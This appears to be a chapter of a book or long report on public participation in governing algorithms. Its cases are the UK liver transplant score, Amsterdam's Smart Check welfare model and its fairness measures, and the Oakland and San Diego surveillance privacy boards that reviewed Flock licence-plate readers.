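Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, needed a liver and found out by accident that an algorithm would decide whether she got one. The *Financial Times* told her story in November 2023, and Narayanan and colleagues retell it. Her liver doctors did not know even the basics of how the algorithm's score worked. There was no way to appeal the score, and no doctor could override it. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff told her repeatedly that she would not understand.

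Meredith then found a website that calculates the score. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who co-wrote the *Lancet* paper on cancer, had built it with his team. A user enters a patient's details and sees the result, so changing only the age shows its effect. Meredith discovered from the calculator how heavily the scheme favoured older patients.

She could hardly have learned this from the official papers, although they print the weights. For patients without cancer, the methods paper gives a hazard ratio of 0.87 for each year of age, which makes older patients look safer. But the model also uses the square of a patient's age, and the paper rounds its hazard ratio to 1.00. If age goes into the formula in years, a true value of 1.001 would give a 62-year-old about a fifth of a 30-year-old's predicted death rate, while a value of 1.002 would give the 62-year-old about four times the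 30-year-old's rate. Both values round to 1.00, so a reader cannot tell whether age raises or lowers the predicted death rate.

Other evidence supports what she found, though not the strongest claims about it. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. The 2021 simulations do not support that claim, since people under 40 ranked first for dozens of livers. But younger patients' waits have grown longer relative to those of older patients. According to *Personnel Today*, patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. Under the new scheme, the gap grew to 156 days.

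### The case for the scheme

The scheme's defenders say that it saves lives. Allen and colleagues compared the periods before and after the launch and found that significantly fewer people died on the waiting list. Patients also lived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. The designers had promised these outcomes. If people over 60 are closer to death, offering them livers first should prevent deaths, and a longer wait may be acceptable for those who survive it.

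The comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the score. The country began sharing livers nationally at the same time, which would have helped very sick patients in areas with few donors under any formula. Deaths on the list had also been falling for most diseases before 2018, according to the progress report of May 2020. And a count of deaths on the list is bound to favour a scheme that ranks people mainly by their risk of dying there. The count leaves out the years that a younger patient spends too ill to work.

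In July 2023, four doctors at hospitals in Leeds and London replied in *The Lancet* to the criticism about cancer (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*). According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The argument about stable livers could justify a lower place for some cancer patients, but it does not explain why, of two people with the same test results, the one with a tumour should expect to live longer. The critics, Stutchfield, Attia and Rowe (2023), responded in the same issue under the same title.

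Ian Rowe, a critic, and Varuna Aluvihare, a defender, had both belonged to the group of eight that revised the score. The argument that led to the correction took place largely among specialists who already had the data. Patients could join in only after some of those specialists had published their doubts and put a calculator online.

### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant opened a formal review of the scheme and asked patients and the public for their views. The British Liver Trust helped by explaining the possible aims in everyday language. A scheme can put first the sickest people, the people who will live longest with a new liver, or the people who will gain the most time from it. A different person would get the liver under each rule, and the charity listed the arguments for and against each in a short table. It also told patients that the current scheme compares people's chances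 of being alive in five years, which the policy's definition leaves out.

In a joint response in April 2025, patient charities asked for an independent check of the algorithm, a review of the weight given to age, and the inclusion of quality of life in the score (PSC Support, *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response*, 2025). They also wanted the monitoring committee to continue, with patients involved.

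The draft report accepted much of this. PSC Support, which represents people with a bile duct disease often diagnosed in patients' twenties or thirties, set out the report's main recommendations in *NLOS*, a September 2025 statement. The report recommended a simpler score based on need, without age as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended adding measures of quality of life, a way for patients to appeal, and a tool people could use to calculate their own priority.

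A score based on need would be a smaller change than it sounds, because the present score already ranks people mostly by need. How the score treats age matters more. If the formula ignores age, a 30-year-old and a 62-year-old with the same test results rank equally. Narayanan and colleagues dislike simply deleting age. They would rather collect better data or adjust the formula until the ages of recipients match what society considers fair, which someone would have to determine.

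Quality of life is harder still to include. PSC Support's members describe their time on the list as "years lost", and a score that counts only deaths gives that no weight. But the charity accepts that doctors lack a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose, and such measures can count against disabled people. In a small online survey of 172 British laypeople, reported in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, 2023), most wanted decisions to take account of urgency, years of life gained, age and quality of life. Most rejected a patient's future contribution to society, which the Seattle committee had weighed. They also wanted past and future drinking to count. Many doctors would resist that, so a lay board with real power over the algorithm's aim might well choose a rule that the profession dislikes.

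The review also found that the health service had failed to make changes to the scheme that its own experts had agreed more than five years earlier. PSC Support called this deeply concerning and asked for computer systems that could be changed quickly. Until the new scheme has been shown to work, the charity wants local doctors to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts stopped. Some of its members had low scores and got transplants only because a doctor could give them one of those livers.

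The review was complete by the end of 2025, and Manas announced that Rowe and a colleague, Lisa Mumford, would lead its implementation. Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant were still examining what effects the recommendations would have. The patient partners had taken their seats, and a new Patient Advisory Group was due to meet in early 2026. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, which includes age as an input. NHS Blood and Transplant does not appear to have announced a replacement by late 2026.

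## Amsterdam's welfare screening model and its citizen council

In Amsterdam, a council of welfare claimants and their advocates told the city to stop developing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch). The system allocated investigations by picking out welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud, so that staff could look into them. The council objected to the whole system, whereas British patient groups had objected to one part of the liver formula. The city continued anyway, tried the system on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

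Caseworkers in Amsterdam read welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings or turn up at their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city adviser cited in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which also ran in MIT Technology Review.

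The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. They hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. They also wanted to avoid a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud and, over six years, falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

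### How the model scored an application

The city's data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

Outsiders know this much because the city shared the model's code and documents with Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. The newsroom's *The Limits of Ethical AI* says it asked for them in 2023 and, to its surprise, received them at once. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which in its basic form calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds the contributions up. A caseworker can therefore see, for example, that an applicant's assets raised the score and the housing situation lowered it. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and according to Lighthouse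 Reports, applications that scored above 0.56 went on for further investigation.

Employees reviewed flagged applications before any decision was made. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, describes three steps. One employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

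The model was trained to predict "investigation-worthiness", as city staff had judged it in the past. The city admitted that these judgements were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect foreigners, the model could also flag them too often, even though nationality was not an input.

### The council's advice

The Participation Council (Participatieraad) advised the city on welfare and work. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van de Verordening op de Participatieraad* (2015), the ordinance that set it up, allowed up to 15 members. At least five seats were for welfare claimants or people in sheltered work, who sat as individuals. The rest were for candidates from organisations that represent these groups, including trade unions.

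The ordinance offered some protection against capture. The council nominated its own new members, although the city executive appointed them. Nobody who carried out the welfare laws for the city could join. The city also had to ensure that claimants did not suffer for anything they did as members. But a city employee served as the council's secretary, and the city paid the council's expenses.

The council had only advisory power. The executive had to explicitly consider its advice but could reject it. The council had four weeks to answer a request, or eight with an extension, and the city did not consider late answers.

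In late 2021 the Smart Check team briefed the council in detail on the system's purpose, its data, the factors it considered, the bias analysis so far and how the system would change the staff's work, and then answered questions. New York's task force of specialists had never received such a detailed briefing. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's account of the project, describes the council's input as valuable. After two more meetings, the council told the city in March 2022 to stop.

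Openresearch.amsterdam lists three concerns the council raised. The council thought it was discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. It also considered the use of so much personal data out of proportion to the problem, writing in its letter that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

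The city followed the citizen council's advice on details by removing age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, reducing the number of inputs, and taking more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. It continued with the project despite the council's advice to stop. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project, and the council stopped taking part.

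Openresearch.amsterdam calls the council's role "crucial". That is true of its effect on the model's list of inputs, but the members had not asked for a better list. On Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, this is placation, which means residents may advise but officials keep the right to decide.

### Four ways to count wrong flags

In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the city's analysts tested the first model. They ran it on the previous year's applications, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

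Whether a model like this is fair depends on how one measures fairness. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the first model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch citizenship. The numbers in brackets give the results per 1,000 applicants in each group, rounded to whole people.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.04% (530 of 1,000) | 34.58% (346 of 1,000) |
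| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.68% (177 of 1,000) | 13.70% (137 of 1,000) |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 43.88% (177 of 403) | 25.86% (137 of 530) |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 33.33% (177 of 530) | 39.60% (137 of 346) |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the last because flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong.

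The last three rows divide the same numbers of wrong flags, 177 and 137, by different totals. The totals differ because the groups differed in how many applicants staff had judged worth investigating. The figures imply that the number was 597 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants in the data, compared with 470 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants.

No adjustment can make all four measures equal while that difference remains, unless the model never wrongly flags anyone. If the city flagged the same share of both groups, and the same share of those flags were wrong, both groups would have the same number of wrong flags per 1,000 applicants. But only 403 non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 530 Dutch applicants, so non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would be more likely to be flagged.

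Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, wrong flags as a share of the whole group. Officials wanted people in each group to be equally likely to be investigated needlessly. They rejected the fourth measure because they thought it reflected the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable people.

A Dutch applicant could reply that a flag should mean the same thing for everybody, and that the city would be investigating Dutch people on weaker evidence. An honest non-Dutch applicant would probably care most about the third measure, the risk of being investigated despite having done nothing wrong. The city's choice would not have made that risk equal. If the city had cut wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch figure of 137 per 1,000 applicants, it would still have flagged 34 percent of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26 percent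 of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate.

Choosing between these measures is a value judgement, and in Amsterdam city officials made that choice. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the elected city council, told the Pulitzer Center that questions such as "What is bias?" belong to politics or ethics and that nobody can put them into a checkbox.

All four measures also depend on the staff's judgement of who deserved investigation. If staff were too quick to find fault with applications from non-Dutch people, some of the 597 had done nothing wrong, and the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse than the table suggests.

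### Correcting one bias

The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they fixed the bias, so they reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less.

In an invented set of 50 Western and 50 non-Western applicants, staff judged 20 of the Western and 30 of the non-Western applications worth investigating. Counting each of the 20 as 1.25 cases and each of the 30 as 0.83 gives both groups a total of about 25. The remaining applications get the opposite weights, 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western, which makes those totals equal as well. Nationality and suspicion are then no longer linked in the weighted cases, so a model trained on them is less likely to use an applicant's address history as a clue to nationality.

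The method worked in Amsterdam's tests. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the fourth measure grew, as one would expect, because the first non-Dutch applicants to drop off the list are likely to be the doubtful cases. If the city removed 80 of the 530 flagged non-Dutch applicants in the table, and half of those had been flagged by mistake, 137 of the remaining 450 flags would be wrong. That is 30 percent, even further below the Dutch figure of 40 percent.

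The correction also harmed full-time parents. Lighthouse Reports found that they were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged and that reweighting widened the gap. A city spokesperson confirmed that the bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned in a letter that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. For example, if the model wrongly flags 10 percent of migrant men and 18 percent of migrant women, and there are equal numbers of each, the rate for all migrants is 14 percent, about the same as the Dutch figure in the table. But when the city compares smaller groups, it is harder to tell bias from chance.

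The model was explainable in that a reader could see how much each of the 15 inputs counted, but somebody still had to run it on real applicants and count the errors to find out which groups it wrongly flagged. For that test, the city also had to keep records of nationality and age, which the model did not use.

### Two accounts of the pilot

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The city's summary and the journalists' analysis differ on what happened.

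| | Openresearch.amsterdam | Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to August 2023 | June to August 2023 |
| Performance | Appeared better than the old method | Barely changed from the old method |
| Burden on applicants | Fewer false positives | More investigations |
| Bias | Analysis inconclusive | Women and Dutch nationals more likely to get wrong flags |

The Algorithm Register gives a third set of dates, April to July. The dates may differ only because the sources define the start differently, since the Pulitzer Center describes a launch with a limited set of applicants.

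The disagreement over performance is more serious. If the city investigated more people and found problems in about the same share of cases, needless investigations must have increased. Both accounts could be right only if they are based on different counts. For instance, the city may have counted only people who were fully investigated after an employee had checked the flag.

Lighthouse Reports has the better evidence. It sent its own tests to the city, whose staff ran them on the real data and returned totals for eight demographic comparisons, before and after reweighting. This kept applicants' records private but required some trust in the city, which could not exactly reproduce its own earlier results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, finds that independent evaluations of systems in use are still comparatively rare.

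The sources also disagree about whether anyone ran the old process alongside the new one. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no caseworker results from the same period to compare it with. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim that the model did better or worse than the caseworkers must compare it with an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

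The city called the evidence on bias "inconclusive," which may be a fairer description than it sounds. Lighthouse Reports found that women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. With twice as many applicants and wrong flags in each group, that figure would fall to about 4 percent. The test results had pointed to bias against men and foreigners instead, and Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal.

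The extra flags are easier to explain because staff had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of claimants. Suppose 50 percent of the training cases and 7 percent of real applications deserved investigation, and the two groups were otherwise similar. A score of 0.56 would then mean about a 9 percent chance that an application deserved investigation. The city could have reduced the flags by raising the threshold, but that would not have removed the bias.

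### Who ended the project

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to stop. De Zwart argued that the system carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated, but the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it.

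Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The elected council had not learned of the project until the month the pilot was due to begin. It endorsed his decision the following April, after a technical session on the results. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

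The childcare scandal, which involved a similar system and had recently brought down the Dutch government, probably made the alderman more cautious. An advisory council cannot punish a city for ignoring its advice, but in Amsterdam the press and opposition parties could.

### Did the council foresee the failure?

The Participation Council advised against Smart Check before the city's test in May 2022 and more than a year before the pilot. It warned of discrimination and doubted that the system would add much value. Both concerns now seem justified, though the official reviewers and Deloitte had approved the project.

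The council's figure of 3 percent also supported a stronger argument than the city seems to have recognised. The first model caught about 44 percent of the Dutch applications worth investigating and wrongly flagged about 26 percent of the others. If 30 of every 1,000 applications deserved investigation, it would find 13 of them and wrongly flag about 250 honest people. These numbers are only a rough guide, because an application can deserve investigation without being fraudulent, but anyone who can work out a percentage can see that the model would flag far more people wrongly than correctly.

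However, the council would probably have opposed even a model that worked. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, and de Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea. Its objections about privacy and democratic control apply equally to an accurate model, so the pilot's failure does not confirm them. A council that opposes every such system will be right whenever one fails, so this case alone does not show whether the council judged this model well or would have opposed any model.

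The council did not find the particular fault either. It had singled out year of birth, which the city removed. The biases that worried the alderman concerned nationality and sex, which were not inputs, and the city found them by counting wrong flags in each group. The council had identified a real risk of bias, and these counts showed whether and where bias occurred.

The council's members thought the city should not profile people who ask for help, an objection to the aim that does not depend on the pilot. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The city could use much of the same data to offer help instead of allocating investigations.

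Stopping Smart Check also left the old bias in place. The city's tests had shown that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. Van der Vliet replied that the council had always said the existing system discriminated. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. In a 2024 draft letter, Gemeente Amsterdam lists safeguards including a second person checking every decision and optional training in working without prejudice.

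### A new council with closer ties to the city

On 24 January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. The stated reason was that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision contains no details of what was wrong and no mention of Smart Check. The city executive had proposed the abolition on 12 December, about two weeks after the alderman ended the pilot. Although the timing looks suspicious, the alderman had by then done what the Participation Council wanted, and the ordinance had always required an evaluation every three years.

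For the next year, the city consulted claimants' organisations without a formal council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) then created a smaller council, with six to twelve members. Its explanatory notes say that, after its experience with the earlier council, the city wanted to take as much work as possible off the members' hands, which suggests that a lack of support was part of the earlier council's trouble.

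City staff now organise the new council's meetings, explain policy to its members and write up their advice as they wish. This could help claimants who have little time or experience of drafting documents, but it also makes members more dependent on the body they advise. The executive chose the first members and appoints the chair, who has no vote. For later vacancies, a committee split equally between the executive's nominees and council members proposes candidates. Nobody who served on the old council may join. The city says this gives other people a turn, but it also excludes everyone who dealt with Smart Check as a council member.

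In October 2025 Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) opened the new council to former claimants and people with relevant professional or voluntary experience, while aiming to keep at least six seats for claimants and their representatives. The extra expertise might help members question a table of incorrect flags. The council still has only advisory power, unlike boards with a formal legal role in approving a city's technology.

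## Privacy commissions in Oakland and San Diego

In Oakland and San Diego, California, a city department that wants surveillance technology, such as new cameras or tracking software, must by law take its plans to the city's board of residents before the city council can approve the purchase.

These systems influence which people and places police focus on. A licence-plate reader photographs passing cars, and software turns the pictures into a searchable record of when and where each car was seen. Officers can use the record to decide whom to stop or question, and they get more leads from streets with cameras than from streets without them.

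Both boards are local and consist largely of residents, but they mix lay people with specialists. In *The Oversight Bloc*, Irani and Alexander (2021) describe the draft law that they and other campaigners wrote for San Diego. The draft reserved seats for organisations serving the communities most affected by surveillance, and for experts in information technology and civil liberties. It also barred anyone with financial ties to companies that sell surveillance technology, which guards against one kind of capture.

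### How Oakland approves a surveillance system

Oakland created its Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, trace it to a residents' campaign against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance project at the city's port. The city passed its surveillance law in 2018 and revised it in 2021. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the procedure:

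1. Before city staff seek money or bids for a new system, they tell the commission's chair, who puts the plan on the agenda of the next meeting.
2. Staff publish an impact report and a use policy. The report covers the system's cost, location, data, "logic or algorithm used", possible bias, alternatives and record in other places. The policy sets legally enforceable rules on who may see the data and how long the city keeps it.
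3. The commission recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it gives no answer within 90 days, staff may go to the council anyway.
4. The council holds a public hearing. It must consider the commission's advice and then find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, that the plan safeguards civil rights and liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.
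5. Each year, staff report on how they used the system. The commission recommends keeping it, changing the policy or ending its use. The council then reviews its earlier finding, and if it withdraws the finding, the city must stop using the system.

The commission advises the council, which has the power to stop a system. The commission can delay a new system by staying silent, but for no more than 90 days. But for systems the city was already using when the law passed, if the commission misses its deadline and the council then fails to approve the system within four meetings, the city must switch it off until the council approves it.

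The annual report gives the commission much of the information that the imagined housing board lacked. Staff must say who they shared data with, which police districts the system covered, what residents complained about and whether anyone broke the rules. They must also record the race of each person subjected to the technology, unless the commission decides that this would be too burdensome or intrusive. Amsterdam's analysts could find the bias in Smart Check only because the city had kept similar records.

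Anyone can sue to enforce the law. A person whom the city has surveilled illegally can recover at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the breach, whichever is more, plus legal costs. A year-long breach would cost the city at least $36,500 for each successful claimant. The commission itself can't punish a department that breaks the rules, but the risk of a lawsuit gives departments a reason to follow them.

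Software that forecasts where crimes will happen, or who will commit them, allocates police attention more directly than a camera does. Oakland's 2021 revision bans it. The ordinance states that such software uses arrest data, which can encode racist policing and lead the software to predict too much crime in minority neighbourhoods. This is a fault in the estimate, because arrests are a poor measure of crime. The commission helped bring about the ban. A September 2020 commission agenda (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2020) lists the ban among amendments under three names, including those of Brian Hofer and Henry Gage, who were the commission's chair and vice chair in 2025.

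### Volunteers without staff

The procedure demands a lot of the people who run it. According to Pandey and Saxena, all nine commissioners were volunteers, and they had no full-time staff to get information from city departments or press them to follow the rules. Two of the nine seats were vacant in September 2025, and only five commissioners voted at the June 2026 meeting.

City departments did not always cooperate. In 2021 the organisation Secure Justice sued, arguing that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the law by not providing documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena describe this as the commission chair's lawsuit. Volunteers who can sue for documents have a stronger right than members of most advisory boards, but suing is a slow and expensive way to get the information they need for monthly meetings.

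The commission has the most influence before a purchase, because a department that wants a new system can't get a vote without submitting the report. Once the system is running, the department has less reason to answer questions.

Specialists on New York City's task force on automated decision systems, which worked in 2018 and 2019, struggled to get data from the city and could not agree on what counted as such a system. Oakland's ordinance avoids much of this disagreement by defining what it covers. It includes license plate readers, gunshot detectors and social media monitoring, and excludes ordinary payroll and accounting databases.

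### Oakland's plate readers

The Oakland police began using cameras from Flock Safety in 2024, and by late 2025 the city had about 300. The police then proposed a two-year, $2.25 million contract that would add about 40 cameras and bring private camera feeds into the system.

In October 2025, Oakland's privacy commission voted 4-2 to recommend that the council reject the new use policy. Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025) reports that members worried about data sharing and the vendor. Residents feared that federal immigration agencies would get the data.

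Oakland's commission does not reject everything it reviews. Its minutes show that it unanimously accepted a police report on technologies that had been in use since 2022 (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2025). Commissioners had asked what data the police collected, and Hofer, then the chair, said the benefits outweighed the cost. A refusal from this commission therefore gave Oakland's council some information about the Flock proposal itself, whereas Amsterdam's council might have opposed any welfare model.

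The council's public safety committee split 2-2 on the proposal in November. The full council approved it 7-1 in December after four hours of discussion, according to KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*. Carroll Fife cast the only vote against, so Rowena Brown, who had opposed the contract in committee, must have changed sides.

Changes to the terms may have helped win votes. Particle News lists amendments that ban sharing data with immigration authorities, require two approvals for any new data sharing and order a quarterly independent audit. These changes respond to the commission's worries, although it had recommended rejection. Amsterdam's officials had likewise removed some of the inputs their council disliked and carried on with the model. Members of the Oakland commission resigned in the weeks before Oakland's council voted.

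The city then failed to sign the contract. *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026), by a local reporter who writes as the Oakland Observer, reports that the police confirmed this in August 2026, eight months after the vote. The police kept using the existing cameras, probably under an older agreement with the California Highway Patrol. The Observer has seen speculation that the city is waiting for the result of a lawsuit, but knows of no firm explanation. The extra cameras and private feeds, which the police had called necessary, had not arrived. It is unclear whether the audits and other new safeguards apply while the contract is unsigned.

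According to the annual report, the cameras recorded license plates about 638 million times in 2025, or roughly 1.7 million times a day. A commissioner who looked at one capture every second without a break would need about 20 days to review one day's captures, so the commission can only work from totals and records of who searched the data.

Sources disagree about whether agencies outside California could access the Oakland police department's Flock data. Oakland North (2025) reports that a police lieutenant, Gabriel Urquiza, said the department had kept those agencies out since it started using the cameras. The Observer, citing the 2025 report, says that dozens of agencies, some of them outside the state, could look at the captures. An auditor with the full search log could probably settle the question in an afternoon. Hofer, by then the commission's former chair, sued the city over the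 police department's conduct in November 2025.

### San Diego's streetlights

A fight over cameras led San Diego to create its board. About ten years ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors that would count traffic and find free parking spaces. The city's sustainability department had proposed them. More than 3,000 of the lights also had cameras, and in 2018 the police began using the footage to solve crimes.

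Khalid Alexander, a community organiser, heard about the cameras from a fellow activist in July 2019 and went to a public forum on them. The only other people there were the three presenters. Within months, thirty groups had formed a coalition called TRUST SD, which included workers from technology companies.

These workers gave the coalition the technical expertise that Providence residents had lacked when a city official justified the playground plan in technical terms. At one forum, a police officer said the streetlights did not record private property. After a computer engineer pressed the point, the officer explained that the cameras did record it and that software removed it afterwards. Another technology worker read the city's contract with General Electric, which made the lights, and found that the company owned the data.

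The mayor switched off the city's access to the system in September 2020, and two months later the council unanimously approved the coalition's draft law. The draft resembled Oakland's law and included a Privacy Advisory Board to make recommendations. But Irani and Alexander write that the cameras kept recording for the company that had bought the network, because the city did not control them. A council that can end its own use of a system may not be able to stop the vendor from using it.

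The law took its final form in 2022, after the police had won changes. Gizmodo reports that one change exempted city employees working on behalf of federal agencies such as the FBI. Another capped the legal fees a court could award to people who successfully sued the city. The cap makes it harder for a resident to find a lawyer, so a department that breaks the rules is less likely to face a lawsuit.

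### What the board advised, and what the city did

In 2023 the San Diego police wanted to install licence-plate readers on streetlights. The board recommended that the council reject the department's policies for using them. DSA San Diego, a socialist group in the coalition, says the board found that the policies broke the surveillance law and failed to protect residents' rights. The city installed the readers anyway in 2024, with 500 cameras and software from Flock.

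That year the council also weakened the law. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) reports that the city no longer has to put tools such as databases and security cameras through public review. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the law "partly defanged". Axios describes the original law as requiring both the council and the board to approve surveillance technology, but in practice the board's role was advisory, and its refusal in 2023 did not stop the council from going ahead with the plate readers.

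In June 2026 a majority of the council voted to keep the Flock contract. On 13 October Councilmember Stephen Whitburn announced that he wanted to end the contract, which gave opponents a majority, according to *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (McWhinney, 2026). A committee voted to end it the following week, and on 16 November the full council agreed 7-0, with two members absent.

This time the shutdown covered the equipment too. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune story reposted by the immigrant and refugee organisation PANA, reports that all but two police administrators had lost access by noon the next day. By the end of the week, Flock said it had disconnected its services. The hardware company agreed to remove the cameras for free. The police kept images they had already saved as evidence, and the rest were due to be deleted. San Diego appears to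 be the largest American city to have shut off a network of mounted plate readers.

### The board or the campaign?

The timing suggests that the council changed its position mainly because of pressure from outside the board. The board gave its advice three years before the vote, and the council did not follow it. Nothing suggests that the board gained power between June and November 2026, but several council members changed their minds. Hindmon and Rusch (2026), in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, connect the change with growing concern about privacy and abuse by law enforcement.

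The Union-Tribune calls the TRUST SD coalition "key" to ending both camera systems. It also mentions fears of government overreach during the Trump administration's immigration crackdown and growing opposition to Flock around the country. By November 2025, NBC News had counted eight cities that had paused or cancelled Flock contracts since the summer. In 2022, a coalition member said that only Oakland and San Diego had put a civilian board into a surveillance law, so most of the eight cities probably acted without one.

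The law still helped the campaign. It required annual reviews, and EFF reports that as the first one approached, the coalition used it to call on the council to scale back the plate readers. DSA San Diego cited the police department's annual reporting as proof that the board had been right in 2023. Irani and Alexander had expected this. They saw the law as a way for residents to learn about a technology in time to organise against it, and warned that without such organising, a community board might rubber-stamp policies.

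Oakland's campaign had most of the same advantages but lost its council vote. The Stop Flock Coalition's *Tell City Council* claims that residents sent more than 5,000 letters to the mayor and council. San Diego's council voted almost a year later, when opposition to the company had grown. It had voted to keep the cameras just five months earlier. Oakland's council might have decided differently if it had voted in November 2026.

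### How a refusal drops out of the record

Pandey and Saxena offer a more general explanation of why cities consult residents so often and change so little. They argue that agencies fall into a "legibility trap" by recording participation in categories chosen beforehand, such as the number of meetings and attendees and the topics of comments. These categories have room for suggestions to improve a system but not for demands that it not be used at all, so such demands tend to disappear from the official account or turn into something milder.

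They tested the idea on 22 documents about three cases: eight from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seven from Detroit and seven from Oakland. For each document, they asked who speaks, which words describe residents' contributions and which describe official decisions, and where residents' views appear. They also looked for claims that residents had made elsewhere but officials had left out.

Allegheny County's child welfare agency has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, the tool gives the family a risk score to help staff decide whether to investigate. A public document about the tool says that community engagement was a priority and that the county held six meetings. The county's own evaluation lists the people it consulted: staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. No document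 records that families whose data the tool uses took part.

Separate research had found that parents objected that the tool treated poverty as a sign of bad parenting. They were objecting to the tool's aim, or at least to the proxy for it. The official documents discuss the tool's accuracy and whether it treats races differently, a disparity that caseworkers partly corrected, but never mention the parents' objection as something the designers considered. 412 Food Rescue's project made a similar substitution by having pantry staff speak for the people who ate the food, but its researchers openly said so.

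Detroit residents took part in a decision about facial recognition and lost. The police had signed a contract for the software in 2017 without the council's approval. When the council voted on extending it in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty told members that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate voted for the contract, explaining that crime victims wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that Tate's reasoning treated Petty's argument about racial surveillance as one preference to weigh against another.

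Tate's reply did not address Petty's argument. But a document can't show whether the council was unable to register the argument or understood it and disagreed. The account of this exchange also comes from WDET, a local broadcaster, so it is little evidence of how the city's own records treated what Petty said. Pandey and Saxena themselves list opposition to the contract among the things Detroit's records did contain.

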